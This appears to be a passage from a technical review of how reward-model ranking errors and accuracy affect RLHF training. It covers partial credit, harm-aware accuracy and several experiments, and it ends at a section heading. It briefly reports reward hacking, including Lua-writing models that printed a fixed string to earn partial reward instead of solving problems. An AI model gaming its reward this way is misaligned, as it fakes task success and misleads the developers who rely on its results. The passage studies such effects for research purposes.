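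Errors on improbable answers also do little, because the push on an answer is proportional to its probability. The paper proves this for exact gradients, so the reason is not just that the policy rarely samples such answers. If the proxy and the ground truth differ only on a set of answers, by at most $\Delta$, then the policies trained on the two rewards stay within $\epsilon$ of each other (in total variation distance) up to time $T$, provided the set's starting probability is at most

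$$\frac{2\epsilon}{\Delta\, e^{10B^2T}}$$

where $B$ is the length of the longest feature vector. The limit shrinks very fast. For $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $B = \Delta = 1$, it is about one in a million at $T = 1$ and about 4 in 100 billion at $T = 2$, so the guarantee covers only short training. If an answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, it will eventually take over even from a starting probability of one in a million, after something like a million units of time. An error on an improbable answer can therefore still do harm later on.

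### Why scoring a mediocre answer too low can help

If a mediocre answer is common and its reward is above average, training makes it more likely at the expense of better answers. The paper illustrates this with a policy that has five possible answers. The best has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8, and the other three have −1. In the hardest version, the policy starts with an average reward of 0. One run uses the true rewards, and the other gives the mediocre answer −1, the same as the three worst.

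| Answer | Starting probability | Logit push, correct scores | Change in probability | Logit push, mediocre answer at −1 | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.05 | +0.050 | −0.004 | +0.095 | +0.006 |
| Mediocre | 0.50 | +0.400 | +0.133 | −0.050 | −0.012 |
| Three bad answers | 0.15 each | −0.150 each | −0.128 in total | −0.015 each | +0.005 in total |

With correct scores, the mediocre answer's logit rises eight times as fast as the best answer's because the policy produces the mediocre answer ten times as often, although its advantage is smaller. The best answer's logit rises more slowly than the average, so the probability of that answer falls. With the wrong score, only the best answer has a positive advantage, and it gains probability from the start.

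Solving the equations numerically shows how far apart the two runs end up. With the wrong score, the best answer reaches 90% after about 15 units of time. With correct scores it is down to about 1% by then, and it keeps falling to about 0.02% while the mediocre answer takes over. At that point the policy gives the mediocre answer nearly every time, so the rewards hardly vary and the gradient almost vanishes. The policy does escape, after roughly 40,000 units. In the paper's plots the delay is shorter when the best answer starts at 10% or 15%, and it also appears when training estimates the gradient from samples. (Initial reward variance would pick the wrong winner here, since it is 0.82 with correct scores and 0.19 with the error.)

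The error harms the policy early in training. It moves the policy away from an answer worth 0.8 before the policy has learned the better one, and the true average reward dips slightly. Until about time 12, training with correct scores produces a better policy.

By the theorem behind the example, training on the correct scores can take arbitrarily longer than training with the mediocre answer at the minimum score, if the best answer's starting probability $p$ is small enough. The proof shows that the time a policy needs to get close to the best reward is at least proportional to $p^{-14/13}$ with correct scores and at most proportional to $p^{-1}$ with the error.

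Those exponents are close together but the constants are far apart, so with the illustration's rewards and a target within 0.1 of the best, the two bounds separate only when $p$ is below about $10^{-78}$. The theorem also requires the policy to start out giving the mediocre answer more than 90% of the time and the best answer less than about once in a million. The theorem therefore proves that the effect exists and can grow without limit, but the evidence that it matters at ordinary probabilities comes from the simulations.

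Jincheng Mei and colleagues identified this pull in 2020 and showed that a policy takes a long time to leave a suboptimal answer once it has concentrated there. *Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2022) calls the pull a "gravity well" and notes that the best answer's probability may even fall. The new theorem shows that training can make a policy concentrate on a suboptimal answer.

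A different update rule can weaken the pull of a mediocre answer. In *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, Mei and Osband (2026) weight each answer according to its advantage and how improbable it is. For simple policies, in a limiting case of their rule, they prove that the escape time grows only with the logarithm of the starting probability ratio, whereas standard policy gradient can take exponentially long. With such a rule, underrating the mediocre answer would help much less.

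Language models show some sign of the same bias. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) reports that GRPO rarely reinforced correct solutions to which the policy assigned low probability. But the paper attributes this to the optimizer, and the GRPO objective itself does not favour probable solutions, so the cause may be different.

### Two kinds of harmful error

The best-known harmful error, scoring a bad answer above the best one, leads to reward hacking.

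The other kind of error follows from the theorem by swapping the proxy and the ground truth. Suppose the answer that scores 0.8 in the illustration is really worth −1. The best answer still has the highest score, so a perfect optimizer would find it, but policy gradient stalls at the overrated answer on the way. An accuracy benchmark can miss this error entirely. If it only compares the best answer with bad ones, the reward model gets every comparison right.

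*Agnostics* (2025) trained a Qwen 3 model with 4 billion parameters to write Lua programs. A program that passed all the tests earned a reward of 1, and in one experiment a program that ran without crashing but printed the wrong output earned 0.2. The models learned to earn this partial reward. They often introduced a "draft" program that ignored the problem and printed a fixed string such as "0", and they solved fewer problems than a model trained without the partial reward.

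### Similar answers change the result

Real answers share features. A solution with one arithmetic slip has most of its steps in common with the correct solution, while a vague answer may have very few. To see the effect, the researchers reran the five-answer illustration with overlapping features for the best and the mediocre answer. They also lengthened the best answer's feature vector from 1 to 1.5, which raises its own push from 0.05 to about 0.11.

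When the two answers overlap positively, with an inner product of 1.06, the mediocre answer's rise adds 0.42 to the push on the best answer's logit. That logit then rises faster than the mediocre answer's, and the policy no longer stalls. With an inner product of −1.06, the same 0.42 is subtracted from that push, so the best answer's logit falls and the policy stalls for longer than it would with no overlap. For some starting policies with negative overlap, the paper proves that training never gets past the mediocre answer's reward, even though some parameter values would give the best answer almost all the probability.

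Similarity between answers can also make the helpful error harmful. If the mediocre answer's overlap with the best one is positive and large enough, pushing the mediocre answer down also pushes the best one down, and the policy never gets close to the best reward. A middling score for a bad answer can become helpful if that answer is similar enough to the best. So knowing the order of two answers, their scores and their probabilities is not enough to tell whether an error will help or harm training.

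GRPO training of language models shows a related effect. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) found that making wrong answers less likely can leave the likelihood of correct ones flat or reduce it. According to *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025), which studies models that use search tools, the effect grows when right and wrong answers have similar internal representations, as the equation would suggest. It also grows when the wrong answer was improbable. This is compatible with the harmlessness of errors on improbable answers, because such an answer causes a large update when it is sampled but is seldom sampled.

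### Partial credit

The theory applies to tasks with several requirements, where developers must decide whether to reward an answer that meets only some of them. If the aim is a fully correct answer, partial credit gives a middling score to a bad answer. This may cause the policy to stall when it produces partly correct answers far more often than fully correct ones.

To test this, the Princeton researchers took 4,000 prompts from UltraFeedback and added the same two instructions from IFBench, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, to each prompt. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO for 1,000 steps, sampling 96 answers per prompt. One reward gave 0.5 for each instruction the answer followed, while the other gave 1 if the answer followed both and 0 otherwise.

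In one pair of instructions, the response had to start with a verb, and each word had to start with the next letter of the alphabet. The first instruction was much easier for the policy. With partial credit, the policy learned only the easier one, while all-or-nothing reward could teach it both. In the other pair, the response had to contain exactly 13 numbers and put each word on a new line. The policy followed these two instructions about equally often at the start, and both kinds of reward worked well. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and OLMo-2-1B-Instruct showed the same pattern with other pairs.

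Once the policy always follows the easy instruction, answers score 0.5 or 1 under partial credit and 0 or 1 under all-or-nothing reward. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the two sets of advantages are identical. Any lasting harm from partial credit must therefore come from earlier in training, when learning the easy instruction made answers that follow the hard one rarer, as happens to the best answer in the five-answer illustration.

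All-or-nothing reward succeeded in only about half of the runs on the uneven pair, and in the rest the policy learned neither instruction. Success depends on sampling enough fully correct answers early in training. If one answer in 1,000 is fully correct, only about 9% of groups of 96 contain at least one, and the other groups give no update.

For two other uneven pairs in the appendix, the policy quickly learned both instructions under partial credit. One pair asked for every standard punctuation mark and at least seven names from a list. The other asked for a response that starts with a verb and counts from 10 to 50, printing only multiples of 7. All-or-nothing reward also worked for one of these pairs but failed for the other. So a large difference in starting probabilities is a warning sign, but it is not enough to predict which reward will do better.

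Results from other groups are similarly mixed. In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's much larger Llama 4 Maverick on prompts with lists of criteria, and a second model checked whether its responses met them. The share of responses that met every criterion was 51.4% before training, 58.1% after training with all-or-nothing reward, and 53.6% after training with credit for the fraction of criteria met. For an equal mix of the two rewards, the published average is 55.7%, although the three category scores average only 52.8%.

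Fractional credit scored higher than all-or-nothing reward in one category, multi-turn conversations, by 64.4 to 56.4. But it scored only 49.8 on single-turn instructions, below the untrained model's 60.7. Every other model in the paper does better on single-turn instructions than on multi-turn ones, so its two scores may have been swapped. Stalling may not be the only reason all-or-nothing reward did better overall. All-or-nothing reward also matches the way the benchmark is scored, and He and colleagues suggest that judging each criterion separately adds noise.

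Partial credit helps most clearly when full success is very rare. *Bench2Robust* (2026) trains agents to use tools, and 38% of its tasks would have had zero reward variance without partial credit. In *Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* (2025), a graded score built from separate yes-or-no criteria trained the policy better than a 0-or-1 outcome reward, which gave no useful signal for most groups of answers.

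The two rewards can also work in sequence, with partial credit bringing full success within reach and all-or-nothing reward then improving the policy further. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) used puzzles in an invented programming language, on which Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed in all 128 attempts. The model learned nothing from all-or-nothing reward. With partial credit for each test passed, it improved for about 100 steps and then levelled off, with fully correct programs still below 0.01%. Sun and colleagues then switched the model warmed up on partial credit to all-or-nothing reward. Its success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then climbed to nearly 100%.

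Another option is to keep the graded scores and change the average that GRPO compares them with. If four failed answers score −2, −2, −2 and −1, their average is −1.75, so the last one has an advantage of +0.75 and GRPO reinforces it. *CoRPO* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the average from falling below the lowest score that counts as correct. If that score is 0, the same answer has an advantage of −1. Models trained with CoRPO to judge solutions to either coding or mathematics problems did better on the other subject than models trained with GRPO.

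*Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) instead designs partial credit so that the optimal policies are the same as under all-or-nothing reward. An answer that reaches a later step gets full credit for the earlier steps it made unnecessary. Training may still stall under this design. In the five-answer illustration, the policy gets stuck even though the correct scores also make the best answer optimal.

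### Harm-aware accuracy

The Princeton researchers also used their categories to adjust accuracy. A comparison in their data has one preferred answer $y^+$ and one or more rejected answers $y^-_k$. Ordinary accuracy counts it as correct if the preferred answer has the highest score. Harm-aware accuracy counts it as correct if

$$\max_k r(x, y^-_k) < \max\{\, r(x, y^+),\; \bar r(x) \,\}$$

where $\bar r(x)$ is the reward model's average score for the policy's own answers, estimated from 10 samples. Suppose the preferred answer scores 0.2 and the rejected one 0.4. If the policy's average is 0.6, harm-aware accuracy ignores the mistake, since neither answer should attract probability. If the average is 0.3, the mistake counts.

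The adjustment can be too lenient. Whenever it discounts a mistake, the preferred answer has also scored below the policy's average. That low score is harmless or even helpful if the answer is mediocre, but underrating an excellent answer is the one below-average error that does harm. A preference label records only which answer is better, so the metric cannot distinguish the two cases.

The test covered four policies with 1 to 3 billion parameters and 13 reward models with RewardBench 2 scores from 30.6 to 84.1. The researchers trained each policy with each reward model three times, using RLOO on about 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts. ArmoRM was again the simulated judge. The table shows rank correlations with the gain in true reward, calculated from the published averages. It also shows the regret, which is the share of the best available gain that a developer would lose by picking the most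 accurate reward model.

| Policy | Correlation, accuracy | Correlation, harm-aware | Regret, accuracy | Regret, harm-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.14 | 0.29 | 26% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.11 | 0.41 | 18% | 0% |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.21 | −0.19 | 16% | 22% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.34 | 0.34 | 3% | 3% |

The improvement appears only for the two Llama policies. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the two metrics are nearly identical for every reward model, presumably because an untuned policy's own answers score so low that the adjustment excuses almost no errors. The paper puts every correlation below 0.4, and the 0.41 here probably comes from rounding in the published averages. With 13 reward models, a correlation must reach about 0.56 to be statistically significant, and none of these does. The researchers found similar trends with a different dataset, a different simulated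 judge, and a GPT model comparing answers before and after training. When they measured accuracy on RewardBench 2 instead of on the training prompts, both metrics were much worse predictors, with negative correlations.

They also tried giving less weight to comparisons between improbable answers, where the theory treats errors as harmless. This did not consistently help, so those errors were apparently not the main reason that accuracy predicted so poorly here.

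In theory, therefore, ranking errors differ in how much they affect training, but weighting them accordingly has proved difficult. An error's effect depends on the policy, the algorithm and the similarity between answers, and harm-aware accuracy accounts for only part of the policy's influence. Both metrics are also computed on a fixed set of answers, whereas the policy can start producing answers outside that set.

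The reward model internlm2-1_8b-reward shows that these measures can fail to predict bad training results. It ranked 82.8% of the UltraFeedback pairs correctly, more than seven of the other twelve reward models did. It gave OLMo-2-1B-SFT the largest gain of any reward model, 0.281, but was the worst for the other three policies. It lowered Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct's true reward by 1.945, while every other reward model raised it by at least 0.348. The GPT judge preferred the trained policy's answers to the original's less than 1% of the time, so the drop was not specific to ArmoRM. The harm-aware accuracy of internlm2-1_8b-reward for that policy was 85.0%, higher than that of four reward models that raised the policy's true reward.

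## Experiments that vary accuracy and measure the trained policy with a simulated judge

The failure of internlm2-1_8b-reward is a single case, so it does not show how often accuracy is a poor predictor of the trained policy's quality. Estimating that requires many reward models of known accuracy and a simulated judge to score the policies they train. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) created such reward models by corrupting training labels. They found that the more accurate reward model usually trained the better policy, with many exceptions. In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) went further and claimed that moderately accurate reward models train better policies than highly accurate ones, but their evidence is much weaker.

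### Ten reward models that take turns as judge

Wen and colleagues merged eight public preference datasets into about 105,000 training pairs. They made ten versions of this training set, randomly flipping a different share of the labels in each, so that some rejected answers counted as chosen. They trained one reward model on each version, starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta. They then used the same chat model as the initial policy and optimized it against each of the ten reward models, once by best-of-N with N = 1,280 and once by PPO with no KL penalty.

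Each reward model in turn serves as the simulated judge, and the other nine are the proxies. This gives 90 combinations of judge and proxy from only ten policies per method. A proxy's accuracy is the share of RewardBench answer pairs on which it agrees with the current judge.

The outcome is policy regret, the quality lost by optimizing a proxy instead of the ground truth. Strictly, regret is the distance from the best possible policy, which nobody can compute for a language model. Wen and colleagues compare with the policy optimized directly against the judge, under the same settings:

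$$\text{NDR} = \frac{J(\pi_{\text{proxy}}) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi_{\text{judge}}) - J(\pi_0)}$$

Here $J$ is the judge's average score for a policy's answers, and $\pi_0$ is the initial policy. NDR stands for normalised drop ratio, but despite the name, higher values are better. If the initial policy scores 1.0, the judge-trained policy 3.0 and the proxy-trained policy 2.5, the ratio is 0.75, meaning that training on the proxy achieved three quarters of the gain from training on the judge. The ratio can exceed 1 because, as Razin and colleagues found, training on the ground truth does not always improve a policy fastest.

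*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang et al., 2025) proves that a sufficiently low expected error in the reward model on test data guarantees low regret, even in the worst case. But for any fixed level of error, some realistic data distributions still allow high regret, mainly because optimization moves the policy away from the distribution on which the reward model's error was low. The paper also shows that similar problems remain when a penalty holds the policy near its starting point. Experiments are needed to measure how often high regret occurs.

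### How well accuracy predicted the outcome

Wen and colleagues report these correlations between accuracy and the normalised drop ratio:

| Method | Spearman | Pearson | Kendall | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 0.753 | 0.752 | 0.656 | 0.633 |
| PPO | 0.610 | 0.640 | 0.465 | 0.517 |

The Kendall correlation is the share of comparisons in which two rankings agree minus the share in which they disagree. A value of 0.465 means that the more accurate of two reward models produced the better PPO policy about 73% of the time. With best-of-N, it did so about 83% of the time. Wen and colleagues suggest that best-of-N is more predictable because it is a more local and stable form of optimization.

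The mean reciprocal rank measures how well accuracy identifies the best reward model. For each judge, the most accurate proxy scores 1 if its policy was the best, 1/2 if it was second, 1/3 if it was third, and so on. Choosing at random among nine proxies would average 0.31. Choosing by accuracy does better than that, but under PPO the most accurate proxy often doesn't produce the best policy.

Wen and colleagues call the correlation weak, which understates a value of 0.6 or 0.75, but outcomes would still vary widely among reward models of equal accuracy. A Pearson correlation of 0.64 accounts for 41% of the variance in outcomes, so the standard deviation of outcomes among reward models of the same accuracy would be about 77% of that for the whole set. For best-of-N, it would be about 66%.

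The estimates are also less precise than they would be with 90 independent combinations, because the combinations reuse the same ten reward models and ten policies. If the data contain only as much information as ten independent points, the 95% interval for the PPO correlation of 0.64 runs from about 0.02 to 0.90. The results also differ between two nominally identical experiments in the paper. The main experiment has a Spearman correlation of 0.610, but an appendix that varies the KL penalty for the same reward models reports 0.484 at zero penalty. With a penalty of 0.05, the correlation rises to 0.669, but the mean reciprocal rank falls from 0.516 to 0.396. The differences between penalties are not much larger than the difference between the two zero-penalty results, so they are weak evidence about which penalty is best.

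### Which test answers predict best

Wen and colleagues tested whether on-policy accuracy predicts the outcome best by sampling new test answers from four models, including the initial policy. The table shows the Spearman correlation between accuracy on each set of answers and the outcome.

| Source of test answers | Best-of-N | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B (the policy) | 0.644 | 0.648 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.680 | 0.580 |
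| Qwen2-7B | 0.680 | 0.603 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.703 | 0.527 |
| Original RewardBench answers | 0.753 | 0.610 |

Testing on the policy's own answers gave the highest correlation for PPO and the lowest for best-of-N, but many of the differences are within sampling error. Razin and colleagues' reward models did rank differently on-policy and off-policy, but they were trained on different mixtures of answers. Random label flips should damage a reward model's judgment of all kinds of answers, so the choice of test answers should matter less.

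The quality of the test answers mattered more than which model wrote them. Wen and colleagues ranked each prompt's answers by the judge's score and built test pairs from different parts of the ranking. Accuracy predicted the outcome of best-of-N most closely on pairs with a middling answer and a low one, and the outcome of PPO on pairs with a high-ranked answer and a middling one. The PPO result makes sense because an improving policy produces more answers that would once have ranked near the top, so the reward model must tell good answers from average ones. The best-of-N result is more puzzling, since choosing one answer out of 1,280 should depend on the order at the very top. Wen and colleagues attribute the contrast to the two methods' different characteristics but did not test why it occurs. They recommend pairing an answer of average rank with one that is clearly better or worse.

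Using five answers per prompt instead of two, which gives ten pairs to check instead of one, also raised the correlation, from 0.635 to 0.656 for best-of-N and from 0.642 to 0.671 for PPO. With the total number of answers held constant, adding answers per prompt was still generally better than adding prompts, though the advantage shrank as the test set grew. Because human labels cost money per comparison, Wen and colleagues also simulated noisy annotators with a fixed budget of pairwise comparisons. In that simulation, more answers per prompt helped for best-of-N but made no significant difference for PPO.

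They also tried other metrics on the same five answers. Rank correlations between the reward model's scores and the judge's did about as well as accuracy or slightly better, up to 0.677 for best-of-N and 0.688 for PPO. Expected calibration error did far worse, at 0.173 for best-of-N and 0.063 for PPO. It measures how closely the frequency with which the higher-scoring answer is better matches the probability that the Bradley-Terry formula gives for the gap between the two scores.

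The choice of test prompts also affects how well accuracy predicts results, and the pattern is again clearer for best-of-N. Accuracy on mathematics prompts had a correlation of 0.610 with best-of-N results on mathematics, while the correlation for accuracy on any other category was at most 0.343. Under PPO, the correlation between mathematics accuracy and mathematics results was only 0.145, and accuracy on safety prompts predicted results in ordinary chat better than accuracy on chat prompts did (0.611 against 0.349). PPO trains one policy on all the prompts, so training on one category can change its answers in another. Replacing more of the test prompts with paraphrases made accuracy a steadily worse predictor of PPO results and had less effect for best-of-N. A benchmark on unrelated prompts may therefore be a poor guide to RLHF, which fits the negative correlations that *When Errors Can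 Be Beneficial* reports for RewardBench 2.

### From accuracy to real gain

Wen and colleagues also work out what accuracy should predict if reward errors took the simplest possible form. They assume that the proxy reward equals the ground truth plus independent noise, and that both are normally distributed:

$$r = r^* + z, \qquad r^* \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma_r^2), \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

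Answers with high proxy scores are then partly good and partly lucky. This is the regressional form of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimize for it. If optimization raises the average proxy reward by $c$, the expected rise in the ground truth reward is $d \cdot c$, where

$$d = \frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2 + \sigma^2}$$

When quality and noise have equal variance, for example, half of any gain in proxy reward is real.

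To connect $d$ to accuracy, Wen and colleagues write accuracy as an integral, describe the equations as too complex to solve analytically, and plot a numerical solution. But there is a closed form. Take two answers drawn independently. Their difference in true quality and their difference in proxy reward are both normally distributed, and the correlation between the two differences is

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_r}{\sqrt{\sigma_r^2 + \sigma^2}} = \sqrt{d}$$

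The reward model ranks the pair correctly when the two differences have the same sign. Two normal variables with correlation $\rho$ can be pictured as a random point in the plane, measured along two directions that are an angle $\theta = \arccos \rho$ apart. The point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The two measurements have opposite signs only if the point lies in one of two opposite wedges, each of angle $\theta$. Together the wedges take up $2\theta$ of the full $2\pi$, so the error rate is $\theta/\pi$ and the accuracy is

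$$a = 1 - \frac{\arccos \rho}{\pi} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

Solving for $\rho$ and squaring gives the share of the proxy gain that is real:

$$d = \sin^2\!\big(\pi (a - \tfrac{1}{2})\big)$$

The correlation $\rho$ is also the fraction of the gain from selecting by the ground truth that best-of-N achieves when it selects by the proxy, which is what the normalised drop ratio measures. Best-of-N raises the average of a normally distributed score by $k$ standard deviations, where $k$ depends only on N. Selecting by the proxy therefore raises the average proxy reward by $k\sqrt{\sigma_r^2 + \sigma^2}$. Multiplying by $d$ gives the real gain, $k \sigma_r \rho$, whereas selecting by the ground truth would have gained $k \sigma_r$.

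| Accuracy | Share of the proxy gain that is real ($d$) | Share of the attainable gain achieved ($\rho$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 2% | 16% |
| 0.65 | 21% | 45% |
| 0.75 | 50% | 71% |
| 0.85 | 79% | 89% |
| 0.90 | 90% | 95% |

With a reward model that is 65% accurate, a developer who trusted the proxy reward would overestimate the improvement almost fivefold, but best-of-N would still achieve 45% of the gain possible with a perfect reward model. The returns to accuracy diminish: raising it from 65% to 75% adds 26 percentage points of attainable gain, while raising it from 90% to 100% adds only 5.

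### Where the data depart from the noise model

If the noise model were right, higher accuracy would always mean lower regret, and the Spearman correlation for best-of-N would be close to 1, but it was 0.75. When Wen and colleagues plotted their estimates of $d$ against accuracy, some points lay well off the predicted curve.

Under this model, the ground truth reward should also never fall, because a fixed positive share of every proxy gain is real. When the judge was the reward model trained on clean labels, its score indeed hardly fell as best-of-N selected from more answers, but when the judge was the one trained on 15% flipped labels, its score fell noticeably for nearly all the proxies. Accuracy cannot predict this difference, because two reward models that agree on 80% of pairs are each 80% accurate when the other is the judge.

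Wen and colleagues attribute the departures to other forms of Goodhart's law but don't establish which. One possibility is that the proxy's errors have heavier tails than true quality. If the proxy hugely overrates a few answers, the top-scoring answer of 1,280 will often be one of them, and the real gain shrinks back towards zero. If the overrated answers are also worse than average, the policy can end up worse than it started. Best-of-N doesn't always produce such a decline. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026), which used the average of two reward models as the judge, the judge's score did not rise and then fall as N increased to 256.

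The experiment's design also breaks the assumptions. A judge trained on flipped labels has noise that the clean reward model lacks, so the reward model's scores cannot equal the judge's scores plus an independent term. The formula for $d$ therefore fails, although the one for $\rho$ still holds if the scores are jointly normal. The accuracy in the formulas also refers to random pairs of the policy's own answers, whereas the experiment's accuracy was measured on RewardBench pairs, which come from various models.

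Part of the mismatch may arise because the researchers normalized the rewards before estimating $d$. If this gave the proxy and the judge equal variance, the predicted ratio is $\rho$ instead of $\rho^2$, or 71% instead of 50% at an accuracy of 0.75. That would move the whole curve but would not explain why reward models of similar accuracy scatter around it.

### The accuracy paradox

Chen and colleagues used much smaller and older models. They used PPO to train policies from three sizes of T5, a family of Google language models, to write long answers to ambiguous factual questions. The questions came from the QA-Feedback dataset, with 3,853 for training. The reward models used Longformer, an architecture for long texts, and judged relevance, factuality or completeness. They varied the reward models' accuracy by training them for different numbers of steps.

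| Task | Reward model training steps | Accuracy of the reward models | Accuracy of the evaluating model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 2 to 2,852 | 0.49 to 0.69 | 0.696 |
| Factuality | 2 to 1,256 | 0.64 to 0.77 | 0.778 |
| Completeness | 30 to 5,730 | 0.44 to 0.70 | 0.709 |

Chen and colleagues report that the best policy on all three tasks came from a reward model of moderate accuracy, and that the larger T5 models showed the same trend. They attribute this to overfitting, claiming that highly accurate reward models make the policy generalize worse while moderately accurate ones keep training balanced.

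The evaluating models were barely more accurate than the best reward models tested. Errors that are independent of the reward models' errors would mostly average out over many answers and should not favour moderately accurate reward models. Shared errors are more serious, because the evaluating models would then give higher scores to a policy that had learned its reward model's mistakes. The paper does not show whether this happened or which reward models it would have favoured.

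Chen and colleagues also define accuracy differently, as accuracy in binary classification, such as whether a piece of text is factual, rather than the share of answer pairs ranked in the right order. The factuality model was already 64% accurate after two training steps, when it had probably learned little more than which label was more common. That does not help it tell a good answer from a bad one. No reward model exceeded 77%, so the experiment does not cover reward models that are highly accurate by today's standards.

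One problem with the overfitting explanation is that Chen and colleagues measured accuracy on test data, where a reward model that overfits its training data should be less accurate. Overfitting could still make the reward model worse at scoring the new kinds of answers that a policy produces during training, but Chen and colleagues leave tests on such answers to future work. Accuracy and training length also changed together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

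Nor do the reward patterns point to a common mechanism. Compared with the most accurate reward model, the best-performing one gave higher and more variable rewards for relevance, higher and less variable rewards for factuality, and lower and more variable rewards for completeness. The KL divergence of the trained policies was lower for relevance and higher for the other two. (These are averages and variances over training steps, so they do not test Razin and colleagues' theory, which concerns the spread among answers to one prompt.)

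Chance could explain much of the result. The published settings list a single random seed, and the results have no error bars or repeated runs. Chen and colleagues also selected the top-performing instances for their plots. If accuracy had no effect and each task had ten reward models, the best policy would come from a reward model other than the most accurate one 90% of the time. All nine combinations of task and policy size would show this "paradox" 39% of the time, if they were independent. Random variation between reinforcement learning runs can be large enough to matter. *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of models that can decline to act, compared two reward objectives with three seeds each. The differences between seeds were larger than the differences between objectives, and for one objective the measured effect changed sign.

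### Later evidence for and against the paradox

Later experiments test the claim only indirectly. The closest to a direct test is *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026). A generative reward model is a language model that writes its judgment as text, in this case by naming the better of two stories. Raychev and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter judge on pairs of Reddit stories ranked by votes, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They then used it to label the training data for smaller reward models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Some of these models gave only a verdict, while others wrote out their reasoning first. The researchers trained the policies with online DPO, in which the policy keeps writing new pairs of answers and the reward model picks the better answer in each.

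The reasoning reward models agreed with the judge more often than the verdict-only models at every size. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the verdict-only models trained policies with a higher peak rating from that same judge. When the reward model and policy both had 4 billion parameters, the policy trained with the verdict-only model peaked at 961, while the one trained with the reasoning model peaked at 803 and later fell to 501. By then, a policy trained with an off-the-shelf reasoning model had reached 542, although that reward model was only 60.0% accurate, compared with 83.2% for the trained one. Some intermediate versions of the reasoning model also trained better policies than later, more accurate versions, which resembles the pattern that Chen and colleagues describe.

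Online DPO uses only the winner of each pair, so a narrow spread of scores cannot explain this reversal. The cause must be which pairs each reward model got wrong or left undecided. The researchers discarded pairs whose verdicts cancelled out when they swapped the order of the stories. The reversal does not show that lower accuracy helps, because the two kinds of reward model differed in training method as well as format, each result comes from a single training run, and a follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive. Training the 4-billion-parameter reward models also raised both their accuracy and the policy's peak rating, which rose from 476 to 961 for the verdict-only model.

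*Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) provides evidence against a general advantage for moderately accurate reward models. It used PPO to train one policy with a reward model trained on clean preferences and another with a reward model trained on noisy ones. Both reward models had 3 billion parameters, and a reward model from the OpenAssistant project served as the judge. The policy trained with the clean reward model kept improving and had a win rate of 74.3%, while the other lost quality late in training and had a win rate of 48.7%. A general advantage for moderate accuracy therefore remains unproven. It is better supported that a more accurate reward model can produce a worse policy than a less accurate one, even when the same judge measures both accuracy and the final policy.

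### Why flipped labels may flatter accuracy

Accuracy predicted the outcome reasonably well in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, but it may do worse in practice because random label flips are an unusually mild kind of error. Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B 90% of the time. After 25% of the labels are flipped at random, A still wins 70% of the comparisons. With enough data, a reward model fitted by the Bradley-Terry formula would still score A higher, but the gap would shrink from 2.2 to 0.85. The flips make the preference harder to learn from limited data but don't reverse it.

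In practice, random label errors reduce a reward model's accuracy only slightly. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), replacing 25% of the labels with random ones lowered an 8-billion-parameter reward model's RewardBench accuracy from 0.843 to 0.804. Human errors are less random. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) points out that people disagree more on complex or ambiguous prompts, so the errors cluster there. And if annotators tend to favour long answers, a reward model trained on more of their labels will learn that bias more reliably.

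More flips lower accuracy and also shrink the genuine differences between scores, so a ranking by accuracy may partly reflect reward variance. Wen and colleagues did not measure accuracy and reward variance separately.

The ten reward models also had the same architecture, starting point and underlying data. When one of them is the judge, any bias they all share counts as true quality, so it cannot show up as regret. In the usual design, which Gao and colleagues introduced, the judge is much larger than the proxies. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that this size gap imitates human preferences too complex for a reward model to capture fully. A proxy the same size as its judge has an easier task.

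The reward models that developers compare may also be closer in accuracy than the ten in this experiment. If the accuracies varied only half as much and the underlying relationship stayed the same, the PPO correlation would fall from 0.64 to about 0.38.

Accuracy seems to predict policy quality less well in tests with less artificial reward models. Wen and colleagues used public reward models for best-of-N with N = 32 and had GPT-4o grade the results on MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks. Grades rose with accuracy but varied among reward models of similar accuracy. For the 13 reward models in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, the correlation between accuracy and true gain never exceeded 0.34. Those experiments also used smaller policies and a different algorithm, so the kind of error may not fully explain the low correlation. Still, the 0.61 that Wen and colleagues found for PPO is probably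 closer to the best case than to what a developer should expect when choosing among public reward models.

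## What accuracy protects against when training runs long

Coarse reward models work best in short training runs. At first, most of the policy's answers are ordinary, and the reward model only has to separate the bad from the acceptable. Many of the experiments described so far stop at about that stage. When Razin and colleagues trained for six epochs, the gains from the less accurate reward models levelled off first. As training continues, the policy writes answers as good as the best ones in the reward model's training data, and then answers unlike any of them. Further progress then depends on whether the reward model can rank those answers, which is the best argument for caring about accuracy.

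### The rise and fall of the true reward

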